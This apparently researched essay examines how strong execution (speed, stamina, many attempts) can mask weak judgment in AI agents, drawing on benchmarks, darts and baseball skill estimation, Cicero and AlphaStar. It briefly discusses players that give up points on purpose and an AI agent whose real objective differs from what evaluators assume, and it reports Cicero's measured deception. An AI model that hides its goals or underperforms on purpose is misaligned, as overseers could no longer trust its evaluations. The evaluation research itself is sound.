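# When flawless low-level execution hides weak high-level judgment in AI agents

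## What execution and judgment mean in an agent's score

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. It may play a game, repair a program, run experiments on a computer or trade in a market. Developers mostly rate agents by results, such as matches won, tests passed or money made. These results depend on at least two abilities, choosing what to do (judgment) and doing it (execution). Machines can act so quickly, precisely and tirelessly that poor choices barely worsen their results.

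*Execution* means carrying out a chosen course of action, with speed, precision, stamina and freedom from slips all counting as part of it. *Judgment* means choosing the course, which includes setting goals, strategy and priorities and deciding when to change direction or stop. An *execution advantage* is any edge in speed, precision, stamina or number of attempts that an agent has over its rivals or the people it is compared with.

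Research on language-model agents makes much the same distinction in other terms. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Judgment is broader than planning in this sense, because it also includes choosing the goal and noticing that a plan has stopped working. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses "taste" to mean knowing which experiments are worth running before the results are in. An agent without taste can run every experiment correctly and still waste its budget on experiments that weren't worth running.

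Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) illustrate weak judgment. The agents were trying to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They settled on a direction well before the evidence warranted it, relied on narrow data, and kept making small revisions when they needed a different approach. Carrying out the same plan faster or more cleanly would not have helped much. The agents' internal reviews mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright, so they had little indication that anything was badly wrong.

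### One score, two routes

Suppose a program has a fault in one of its 60 modules, and two agents each get an hour to fix it. The score depends on whether the program's tests pass at the end. Either agent will write a correct repair once it works on the faulty module. Agent A spends 25 minutes reading the error logs, narrows the fault down to two modules, and tries those. Agent B reads nothing and goes through the modules in alphabetical order, rewriting each one, running the tests, and undoing the change if they fail. Each module takes 40 seconds, so B needs at most 40 minutes to try all 60, and both agents pass.

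If the tests are slower and a round takes ten minutes, A still finishes, in 45 minutes at worst. B has time for only six of the 60 modules, which gives it one chance in ten. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two original passes.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, built a benchmark to address this difficulty. They point out that the outcome of a single run depends on execution and the environment as well as on the agent's judgment. So they look for a *decision fork*, a point where two attempts at the same task share an equivalent history and then take different directions. Good judgment means picking the direction *c* with the higher expected outcome, E[*U* | *h*, *c*], before seeing the later work, where *h* is the shared history and *U* measures the final outcome.

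Fourteen models had to choose at each fork without seeing what came after it. For the 11 models with usable answers, accuracy at the forks correlated only partly with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs (*r* = 0.63, or 39% of the variance). The four best models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 4.0 points of each other on that test but were 10.7 points apart at the forks. Eleven models is a small sample, and some of the mismatch may be noise.

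Bad execution can also be mistaken for bad thinking. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them at each turn which word to look up, and asked for a running total, so the models had nothing to plan. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, yet even the best model's accuracy on the total fell below 50% within 15 turns. An observer who saw only the wrong totals might have concluded that the models could not reason. Models did far better when allowed to reason before answering, with GPT-5 managing more than 2,100 steps. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between straying from a sound plan and faithfully carrying out a plan that suits the task badly.

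### What can stand in for a good plan

Speed and precision let an agent repair a bad choice before it does much harm. An agent that controls its army perfectly can survive a battle that a wiser commander would have avoided, and one that notices mistakes in a tenth of a second can recover from many of them.

**Stamina** lets an agent complete a task by a long route where a person would have looked for a shorter one or given up. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports Karpathy's view in January 2026 that coding agents never get tired or demoralised and keep working at problems long after a human would have quit. Karpathy also complained that they build on wrong assumptions without checking them, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. About a month later, Karpathy praised their "tenacity" on long tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

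The ability to keep working through a long task is of little use if errors accumulate. Sinha and colleagues model this by assuming that an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and that any error makes the task fail. The agent then completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, which falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. The 99.9% agent can therefore follow a plan ten times longer than necessary and still finish about as often as the 99% agent with the short plan. Sinha and colleagues stress that the formula is a simplification. Real models sometimes recover from errors, and models that answer without reasoning first make more errors once their own earlier mistakes are in their context.

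**Massive sampling** means trying many ideas and keeping whichever works, instead of picking the right one first. An agent that succeeds on one try in twenty has about a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty independent tries, so evaluators who report pass@k (the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct) need to state *k*. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's sketch of AI research that uses this approach, in which a swarm of agents tunes small models and the most promising ideas move up to larger scales. The approach depends on a *checker*, meaning a test, score or proof system that distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. Without a checker, the agent still has to choose among its fifty candidates.

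### The line moves with the level of description

In a war-game agent built in layers, the top layer might choose to take a bridge, which it treats as a single action. The layer below receives that action as a goal and plans a route. The layer that moves one soldier then receives the next point on the route as its goal. Each subgoal is therefore an action for the layer above and a goal for the layer below, so the claim that an agent "executes well but plans badly" is meaningful only if it specifies the layer.

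Search complicates the distinction between execution and judgment. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions before each move. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts how one magazine article dismissed its play in the first game as brute-force calculation and "not artificial intelligence", then credited it with brilliance and creativity for winning the second, from a position where calculation supposedly helped less. The machine was doing the same kind of thing in both games. Searching through positions is a brute-force way of planning, and a program that reliably finds good moves this way has good judgment about chess moves. Canaan and colleagues note that anyone can redescribe any program as mere calculation, so if that were grounds for dismissal, no achievement by a machine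 could ever count as mastery.

One workable convention is to count as judgment whatever settles a choice before the agent commits to it in the task, and to count as attempts whatever the agent tries out on the task itself. The distinction isn't always clear. Agent B's edits are trivial to undo, so its sweep through the modules is much like a search done on the task instead of in its reasoning. In real-time games, a professional player in a busy fight is often limited more by working out the next command than by pressing the key, so actions per minute (APM) partly measures thinking as well as finger speed.

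### Judgment depends on what the agent can do

Darts players mostly aim for the triple 20, the highest-scoring spot on the board. *A Statistician Plays Darts*, by Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, shows that this is often a mistake, because the best target depends on how accurately the player throws. Someone accurate to within 5 millimetres should aim at the triple 20. At 25 millimetres the triple 19 is better, and at 60 millimetres the best target is a little below and to the left of the centre. A poor player who aims at the triple 20 averages about 10.2 points a throw, less than the 12.8 from throwing at random. The same choice of target can therefore be good judgment for an expert but not for a beginner.

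A strategy that works only with superhuman control can be the right choice for an agent that has such control. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument to this effect about AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. A human who copied such a strategy would lose because they couldn't execute it, which doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

Theorists have long made the point more generally. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, reject perfect rationality as a standard because no real machine can meet it. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if its program is the best solution available given its architecture and task environment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality and reaches a similar test, under which an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable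 given what it knows and can do. Some engineers build the idea into their systems. In SayCan, a robot-control system that *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes, a language model proposes steps and the system weights each proposal by what the robot can carry out.

An agent's judgment is weak only if it chooses badly given its own abilities, or fails to choose differently when somebody reduces those abilities. When a round takes 40 seconds, Agent B's blind sweep is certain to succeed within the hour, so sweeping is a reasonable choice. B shows weak judgment if a round takes ten minutes and it keeps sweeping instead of reading the error logs.

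The phrase "fails to choose differently" leaves open how long the agent gets to adjust. An agent may have practised millions of games with fast control and first meet a speed cap (a limit that an evaluator places on its action rate, latency or precision) in the test. It then has to realise on the spot that its old habits no longer work, which is a hard test of its judgment. If its developers retrain it under the cap, the result is more a measure of what their training method can discover.

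Measurements of judgment also depend on execution. Pan and colleagues' benchmark set the correct answer at each fork according to what happened when particular agents followed each branch. A model that is better or worse at execution than those agents might do better on a different branch, so an answer marked wrong could occasionally be right for the model that gave it.

### Comparing machines with people

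Most claims about an execution advantage involve a comparison with humans, and psychologists have worried for decades about how to compare unlike minds. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when a situation calls on that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. They know something about falling objects that their poor motor control hides. Other differences in performance remain even when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, but he still failed to learn its syntax.

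Firestone draws three rules from cases like these:

- Put human limits on the machine. When researchers made image-altering attacks work through a model of the human retina, the altered images began to fool people too.
- Put machine limits on people. When people had to label meaningless-looking patterns from a machine's fixed list, they agreed with its odd answers more often than chance would predict.
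- Where neither is possible, give each side a task that suits it. Image-recognition networks seemed to lack a sharp threshold that humans show when they identify objects from small patches, until researchers let the networks select their own patches.

Capping a game-playing agent's speed applies the rule about human limits. Most of Firestone's examples, though, concern machines that look less capable than they are. An execution advantage creates the opposite risk, that superb control can hide a lack of knowledge. The article calls this "performance without competence". The distinction between execution and judgment does not exactly match the one between performance and competence, because precise control is also a competence, so the issue for an agent's score is which competence earned it.

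Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, add two cautions. First, they argue that a model that adds numbers by a general procedure no human uses is competent at addition, whereas a table of memorised sums is not, because it cannot handle a new case. Likewise, a strange strategy is not in itself evidence that an agent has weak judgment. Second, the same model can fail a problem when it has room for only a little reasoning and solve it when it has more. An evaluator who slows an agent's actions may therefore also reduce its time to think, so worse choices under the limit do not prove that its choices were poor without it.

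Canaan and colleagues go through the ways in which a match between a person and a program can be lopsided, and list seven.

| Dimension of fairness | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information, or does the program get a tidy list where the human has to scroll and click? |
| Output | Do both have the same actions, reaction speed, strength and precision? |
| Experience | Have both spent the same time playing, under the same conditions? |
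| Knowledge | Do both have the same material that others compiled, such as opening books? |
| Compute | Do both have the same computing power, and in what unit would anyone measure a brain's? |
| Psychological | Do fear, joy and mental fatigue affect both? |
| Common sense | Do both know that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth having? |

Between human players, usually only differences in input and output count as matters of fairness. Leagues sort people by weight or disability and ban certain drugs, but a player who knows more, calculates further ahead or stays calmer is simply considered better. When a program has those same advantages, people call the match unfair. Equipping the human to match the program eventually becomes absurd. If the human gets the program's tables, then its search, then the whole program as an aid, one algorithm ends up playing both sides. Canaan and colleagues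 conclude that only a machine practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms. That seems right, so an evaluator can't expect to find a neutral handicap. The evaluator can at best explain which advantage a handicap removes and why that advantage matters.

### When an advantage is simply part of the ability

One could object that there is no reason to discount an agent's speed, patience and many attempts if it always has them. Nobody slows a calculator down before deciding whether it is good at arithmetic. Canaan and colleagues themselves note that a high rate of actions may look unfair in a game but be extremely desirable in real work.

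The objection is correct when the question is what the agent will achieve and the conditions of use match those of the test, with the same speed, the same number of tries, an equally good checker and similar opponents. If a firm's tests always run in 40 seconds, the hour that both agents passed gives it no reason to prefer Agent A to Agent B, and it would be odd to mark B down for a weakness that never affects the outcome.

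An agent's score misleads when people apply it to a setting where the agent lacks the execution advantage it had in the test. Tests can be slow, an action can be impossible to undo, and plenty of valuable work has no checker. The advantage can also disappear without any change in the agent or its task, because it is relative to competitors. The fastest trading program in a market loses its speed advantage when a competitor installs a faster one, and its owner then depends much more on whether the program chooses good trades.

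## Models and component swaps that separate the plan from its execution

A dart lands in the 1, the wedge next to the 20. The player may have aimed at the 20 and missed, or aimed at the 1 and hit it, and the score is one point either way. A coach would want to know which happened, because throwing practice won't help a player who picks bad targets. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both explanations fit the result equally well.

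In *Execution Skill Estimation*, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera say the difficulty arises because an observer sees the action an agent executed but not the one it intended. An observer who knew both could measure execution error as the typical gap between them and assess each intended action on its merits.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, distinguish mistaken goals, plans and actions in agents that pursue a goal over many steps. The same behaviour can fit more than one of these. Turning back for your keys one step out of the house looks like a slip, but turning back at the bus stop looks more like a failure to plan. The researchers built a model that infers the goal of an agent that can make such mistakes, and compared its inferences with those of people watching the same animations. In a maze puzzle with 18 usable participants, the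 two sets of inferences correlated at 0.87. A version of the model that left out planning mistakes did slightly better when the agent had slipped, but much worse when it had planned badly. These results concern how people interpret mistakes, and people can be wrong. Still, the keys example suggests that watching an agent for longer can help distinguish a slip from a bad plan.

### Inferring aim and accuracy from many throws

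*Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) describes a player with two numbers. Execution error, σ, is the spread of the player's throws around the point they aimed at. Rationality, λ, is how reliably the player picks good points to aim at.

The model starts with the value of each possible aim *t*:

*V*(*t*, σ) = E[*R*(*t* + ε)]

Here *R* gives the points for each landing spot and ε is a random miss with spread σ. Because *V* depends on σ, the model assesses each player's choices against that player's own accuracy. The player then picks an aim with probability

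P(*t* | σ, λ) = exp(λ*V*(*t*, σ)) / Σ exp(λ*V*(*t*′, σ)),

where the sum runs over all possible aims. At λ = 0 every aim is equally likely. As λ grows, the player settles on the best one. With only two aims to choose from, worth 10 and 12 points on average, a player with λ = 0.5 picks the better one 73% of the time and a player with λ = 2 picks it 98% of the time. Finally, the dart lands at *x*, which follows a bell curve of width σ centred on the aim.

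To work backwards from the landing spots, the estimator keeps a grid of possible (σ, λ) pairs, all equally likely at first. After each throw it multiplies the weight of every pair by the probability of that landing spot under that pair:

P(*x* | σ, λ) = Σ P(*t* | σ, λ) P(*x* | *t*, σ)

The sum covers every aim the player might have had, so nobody needs to know the real one. After many throws, most of the weight should be on the pairs that explain the whole record. A bad thrower who chooses targets well leaves darts spread around the best target, with fewer farther out. A steady thrower who often chooses badly may leave some darts on the best target and others far from it.

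Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested this on simulated players whose true σ and λ they knew. In the main test, the numbers on the dartboard changed places before every throw, so that each throw required a new decision. They used four kinds of player:

- Rational players always chose the best aim for their accuracy.
- Flip players chose the best aim with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise.
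- Softmax players followed the formula above.
- Deceptive players settled for a fixed fraction of the best expected score and, among the aims that gave it, took the one farthest from the best aim.

An older and simpler method estimates σ from the average score alone, assuming the player always aims at the best spot. With true values of σ from 3 to 150 millimetres, its root-mean-square error after 1,000 throws was about 4 millimetres for rational players. For softmax players the error rose to 26 millimetres, because points lost through poor choice of target were counted as inaccuracy. The joint estimator's error was about 5 millimetres for rational players and 6 for softmax players. Anyone measuring execution from scores therefore has to allow for bad judgment.

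Judgment was harder to estimate. Raw values of λ are difficult to compare because doubling the points on the board halves the λ that describes the same behaviour. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera therefore converted λ to a percentage, where 0% means doing no better than random aiming and 100% means always choosing the best aim. If random aims average 12 points, the best aim averages 20 and a player's aims average 18, the player is at 75%. On the shuffled board, estimates for softmax players were typically off by about 35 percentage points, compared with 5 for rational players. In a game where players had to bring a score of 201 down to exactly zero, the estimates for softmax players were off by about 9 percentage points.

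Large execution errors caused much of the inaccuracy in the estimates of judgment. On the shuffled board, which has a radius of 170 millimetres, the estimates were very inaccurate once σ passed 100 millimetres. At that level of error, it is hard to infer a thrower's aim from where the darts land, and many aims are worth about the same.

This should encourage anyone who studies agents with superb control. A small σ makes an agent's choices easier to infer from its actions, even though it keeps poor choices from showing in the score.

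The deceptive players were the hardest to estimate, with an error in σ of about 15 millimetres on the shuffled board, more than double the error for softmax players. The deceptive players were giving up points on purpose, but the model cannot represent a second goal, so it attributes their odd choices to some mixture of poor target selection and inaccurate throwing. An AI agent whose real objective differs from the one the evaluator assumes would cause the same problem.

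Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested the estimator on real players using Major League Baseball data, which record where each pitch went but not where the pitcher was aiming. They compared the ten pitchers who allowed the fewest walks per inning in 2021 with the ten who allowed the most. A pitcher allows a walk by missing the target zone too often. The estimator received only the pitch locations and a map of how valuable each location was. It rated every pitcher in the first group as more accurate than every pitcher in the second, with σ between 0.64 and 0.73 feet for the first group and between 0.75 and 0.97 feet for the second. This was a fairly easy test because the groups came from opposite extremes.

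No baseball statistic offers a similar check on λ. All 20 pitchers were estimated to be between 86% and 98.5% rational, and the three with the highest λ were all from the inaccurate group. Inaccurate pitchers may learn to aim sensibly, or the estimator may attribute so much of their missing to a large σ that little evidence of poor aim remains. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

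Even estimates of accuracy depend heavily on what the model assumes about misses. The original estimator assumes that players miss equally in all directions and that their accuracy never changes. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, dropped both assumptions and ran the old and new estimators on six pitchers. The old one estimates that Jacob deGrom would put 54% of fastballs in the strike zone when aiming at its centre, and the new one estimates 98%. For Tucker Davidson, the figures are 47% and 95%. The true values are unknown, although the new estimator was far more accurate on simulated players with lopsided errors. Judgment is harder to estimate than accuracy, so such large differences between two reasonable models are a reason to be cautious about either one's estimates of judgment.

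The approach also needs a value for every possible aim. A dartboard provides these values, and researchers needed a separate statistical model to get them for baseball, but nobody has them for a StarCraft battle or a large codebase. For most AI agents, then, evaluators have to intervene in the agent instead of just watching it.

### The two-by-two swap

Suppose an agent has one part that writes a plan and another that carries it out. An experimenter can replace either part and keep the rest, which is a component swap. The replacements might be a reference plan from an expert and an ordinary executor, such as a weaker model or the agent's own executor under a speed cap. That makes four combinations to test, here with invented scores out of 100:

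| | Agent's own executor | Ordinary executor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 70 | 35 |
| Reference plan | 80 | 60 |

When the agent uses its own plan instead of the reference plan, it loses only 10 points with its own strong executor but 25 with the ordinary one. The strong executor therefore hides 15 points of the loss, and an evaluator who tested only the first column would conclude that the agent plans nearly as well as the expert.

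The score falls by 45 points, from 80 with the best combination of plan and executor to 35 with the worst. If the experimenter changes the plan first, the plan accounts for 10 of those points and the executor for 35. If the experimenter changes the executor first, the plan accounts for 25 and the executor for 20. Averaging over the two orders gives a single figure for each part, 17.5 points for the plan and 27.5 for execution, and these still add up to 45.

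The averages don't describe any situation the agent will be in, because it will have one executor or the other. Imagine a second agent that scores 62.5 with its own plan and executor and 35 with its own plan and the ordinary executor, while the reference plan scores 80 and 52.5. Its averages are also 17.5 and 27.5, but its plan lowers the score by 17.5 points with either executor. The first agent's plan lowers the score by 10 points with the strong executor and 25 with the ordinary one. An owner who expects to keep the strong executor can accept that plan, but for one who expects to lose it, a better plan would add 25 points. Neither the average nor the agent's current score shows this, so the owner needs the interaction, which is the 15-point difference between the plan's two effects.

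An interaction can also come from the scale, because scores can't go above 100 and differences tend to shrink near the top. One way to check is to treat the scores as percentages of tasks passed and compare odds. In this example, the reference plan multiplies the odds of success by about 1.7 with the strong executor and about 2.8 with the ordinary one, so the interaction isn't just a ceiling effect.

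Noise is a bigger practical problem, because the interaction combines the errors of all four scores. With 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks in each cell, the interaction's standard error would be about 9 points, too large to be confident about a 15-point difference. With 400 tasks per cell, it would be under 5. Using the same tasks in all four cells usually helps, but few published experiments are nearly this careful, and most fill in only one row or one column.

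### One plan, many executors

Sinha and colleagues filled in the bottom row, where every executor gets the reference plan, with their dictionary task. To compare leading models of 2025, they put many words into a single request and found the largest number of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Because the task requires no planning, this 18-fold range shows that execution alone could produce large differences between models on long tasks.

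To test how earlier mistakes affect later steps, the researchers edited the record of a model's answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect when the record had no errors, were less accurate when it did. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A constant σ would therefore not accurately describe some models.

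Sinha and colleagues use these results to reinterpret a finding by Shojaee and colleagues, who reported that reasoning models collapse on longer puzzles and took this as a sign that the models' thinking was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong.

The experiment can't show how much a model's own plans would hurt its performance, because no model used its own plan. It also keeps the difficulty of each step the same, but in real work a bad plan often leads to more and harder steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

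### One executor, many plans

StarCraft II usually rewards fast, precise control of units, which makes strategy hard to isolate. In a text-based version called TextStarCraft II, a language model only chooses high-level actions, such as attack or defend. A script, the same for every model, turns those choices into game commands.

Wu and Hu (2026) used this set-up in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* to test an agent called EpicStar. The baseline, Chain of Summarization, gives the language model a running summary of recent events. EpicStar also has a memory of won games. It looks up what the winner did at the same moment in a similar position, and either repeats that action or asks the model for a new one. The opponents were the game's built-in players at level 5 (roughly an entry-level human) and level 6 (above average).

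| Opponent and model | Chain of Summarization | EpicStar |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 57.5% |
| Level 5, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 75% |
| Level 6, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.3% | 15% |
| Level 6, GPT-4o mini | not tested | 30% |

EpicStar won more often in every direct comparison, but the evidence is weak. It played 40 games per setting, and only 20 with GPT-4 Turbo, where a 75% win rate is 15 wins and 60% would have been 12. Wu and Hu took the baseline's results from the earlier publication instead of rerunning it. They also removed some hard-coded routines from the attack and defend commands, so the two agents didn't have exactly the same executor. The models are several generations old, so we can't infer much from the win rates about what current models can do.

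In the most informative test, Wu and Hu switched off the step in which EpicStar's language model proposes new actions. The agent could then only reuse what was in its memory, which held 4,592 moments from five games won by a rule-based bot. It still won 24 of 40 games at level 5, compared with 27 for the full agent. At level 6 it won 7, compared with 12. At level 5, a plan borrowed from a simple bot did nearly as well as the full agent, so the language model's strategic thinking during play added at most a few wins. That thinking may have mattered more against the stronger opponent at level 6, though a gap of five games could be luck.

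A larger experiment of the same type tested AI research agents, which try to improve a machine-learning program by proposing a change, running it and deciding what to try next. These agents normally come with their own code editors and other tools, so a better score might just reflect a better editor. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same editor, the same system for running experiments and the same language model, GPT-5.4. The agents differed only in strategy, meaning how they generated ideas, chose among them and remembered past results. Each agent attempted 18 research tasks three times, with 100 experiments per attempt, for a total of 324 attempts.

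The simplest strategy was Autoresearch, Karpathy's greedy program, which keeps a change if it improves the result and discards it otherwise. The most elaborate was the second version of The AI Scientist, which searches a branching tree of ideas and keeps a journal. Their average improvements were nearly equal, at 0.192 and 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's metric. The other four strategies scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

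Despite the near-tie, the two programs differed widely on individual tasks. On one task in self-supervised learning (training without labelled data), the tree search improved the result by 0.113 and the greedy program by only 0.003. On a privacy task the greedy program led, 0.575 to 0.482. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well where many small changes help, and gets stuck where most changes fail. They built a seventh agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stalls, and it averaged 0.208. This supports their explanation only weakly, because they tested the agent on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the explanation from.

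All six agents in FML-bench got their ideas from GPT-5.4, so the experiment held a large part of judgment constant and varied mainly the procedure for managing the ideas. Its results therefore don't show that judgment hardly matters in research. Removing the agents' own editors may also have hurt some of them more than others. Zou and colleagues list this as their main limitation, and it applies to any swap that gives every agent the same components.

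### What won Cicero's games

Swaps can also correct a wrong impression of which ability explains an agent's success. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form and break alliances, and fight over territory. In 2022 an agent called Cicero, which plans its moves and negotiates in ordinary English, scored more than twice the average of the human players in an online league. The Washington Post described it as adept at negotiation and trickery. The result alone couldn't show whether Cicero's success came from its negotiation or its moves.

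Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those three could talk freely in a third of the games and could send only messages about moves in another third. In the rest, the system replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

Players in Diplomacy compete for supply centres, which work like points. The best form of communication, messages about moves, gained players an estimated 0.2 more centres than random messages, but the uncertainty range (−0.5 to 0.9) includes zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 more centres, about 14 times the estimate for messages.

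Copies of Cicero may have little to gain from persuading one another, so this experiment doesn't show how much language helps against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games with human players, who spent more than 200 hours playing in total. Cicero won nearly all of them. But the humans could reliably tell which player was the machine, and Cicero was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were by the researchers' measures. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Cicero won through its choice of moves.

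Choosing moves and choosing what to say both require judgment, so the experiment doesn't separate judgment from execution. It does show that people can credit a win to the wrong ability even when the agent's makers have published how it works. Because the researchers only took language away, the result measures only how much Cicero's own negotiating helped, and a better negotiator might have gained far more.

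### When the borrowed plan doesn't fit

The two-by-two swap assumes that a reference plan is good for whoever carries it out. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, offer a rare test of this, because they tried every pairing of three planners with three executors. The tasks were 158 website chores that five models had failed in 25 attempts without a separate plan. One model wrote a plan from the instructions and a picture of the opening screen, and another (or the same one) then had up to 30 actions to carry it out. Each pairing had five tries per task. For plans written as a numbered list, two of the models produced these results:

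| Share of tasks solved at least once in five tries | GPT-4.1 mini executes | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini plans | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | 7.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini each did better carrying out the other's plans than their own, so the table doesn't show which model plans better. Changing the executor reverses the ranking of the plans here, while in the invented example the strong executor only reduced the loss from the plan.

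These percentages stand for just 8, 17, 11 and 9 tasks, so chance could explain much of the pattern. The reversal appears again when the models write their plans as a narrative, but not when they write them as checklists or pseudocode. The difference in execution is more consistent. When executing plans from the same planner in the same format, Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-4.1 mini in seven of eight comparisons. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that some models suit planning and others suit execution, but their evidence is stronger for the claim about execution.

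A plan written for a particular executor can leave out what that executor will do anyway and spell out what it tends to get wrong. An expert's plan may assume abilities the executor lacks, just as advice to aim at the triple 20 assumes accuracy that a beginner at darts doesn't have. A reference plan that scores poorly may therefore be bad, or it may just be unsuited to the executor. Experimenters can reduce this problem by trying several reference plans or by asking the expert to write one for the executor being tested. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found that even the best general style of planning depends on the task and can differ between models on the same benchmark. Searching among options worked best in a simulated household, while breaking the task into levels worked best for repairing software.

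The executor may also ignore the plan. If an agent receives an expert's plan but drifts back to its usual approach after ten steps, its score would make the plan look worthless even though the agent barely used it. Experimenters need to check the record of the agent's actions before they attribute a score to the plan.

Giving an agent a fixed plan also fails to test whether it notices that the plan has stopped working, which is part of judgment. Zambrano and colleagues also tested a single model that both planned and acted, writing a new plan at every step. With this setup, Gemini solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 5.7% when it followed its own fixed plan. Qwen 2.5 rose from 2.5% to 5.1%, and GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 5.1%. The replanning agents had other faults, such as getting stuck in loops or marking subtasks complete too early. A swap that compares only opening plans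 would miss both these faults and the benefit of replanning.

Some agents can't be split in this way. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II largely by playing against itself, and it learned strategy and unit control together. It has no written plan for an experimenter to replace. A researcher could force a strategy on such an agent, but its control might depend on habits that fit only the strategies it practised, so a drop in its score would be hard to interpret. Language-model agents often have a milder form of this difficulty, since one model writes the plan, carries it out and revises it along the way. People can still label each error in recorded runs as a bad choice or a slip, and an evaluator can still weaken the agent's execution with a speed cap, which requires no access to its parts.

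## Game experiments that limit speed and precision

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, has the best-documented speed caps because DeepMind built two versions within a year and gave the later one tighter limits. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight, all in real time. Players call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units *micro*. Excellent micro can let a weaker army beat a stronger one.

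### The matches shown in January 2019

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in private the month before. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the agent beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, after another week of training, beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Every game used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played a different race.

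AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. Copies with different objectives then played one another in a league for 14 days. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) was surprised that imitation worked at all in such a long game, because small errors lead an imitator into positions that were rare in the human games, where it makes bigger errors. Imitation alone got AlphaStar to Gold level, well below professional standard. For the matches, DeepMind picked the five agents that were hardest to exploit and used a different one in each game, so MaNa could not study one opponent over a series.

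Spectators talked most about AlphaStar's Stalkers, one of the first fighting units a Protoss player can build. A Stalker shoots from a distance and can "blink", or jump a short way, in and out of a battle. Opponents usually respond to Stalkers with Immortals, which are strong against them. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar kept using Stalkers anyway, running three groups at once in hit-and-run attacks until it had destroyed every Immortal. Irpan wrote that AlphaStar sometimes seemed to build Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense".

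Massing Stalkers was a good choice for an agent with that much control, so the wins are weak evidence of what AlphaStar would have chosen with ordinary control. AlphaStar also habitually built more workers than its mines needed. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* lists this among the choices that professionals would question, but Irpan thought it might be sensible too, because spare workers are useful when an opponent raids the base.

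AlphaStar's one loss came in a live game against MaNa during the January broadcast. Earlier agents could see every visible part of the map at once, but this new version, which DeepMind had trained for seven days, had to move a camera around as a human does. MaNa won by repeatedly threatening its base with a flying transport. AlphaStar responded by marching its army back and forth across the map. One commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that a single Phoenix, a flying fighter, would have solved the problem. AlphaStar instead chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units.

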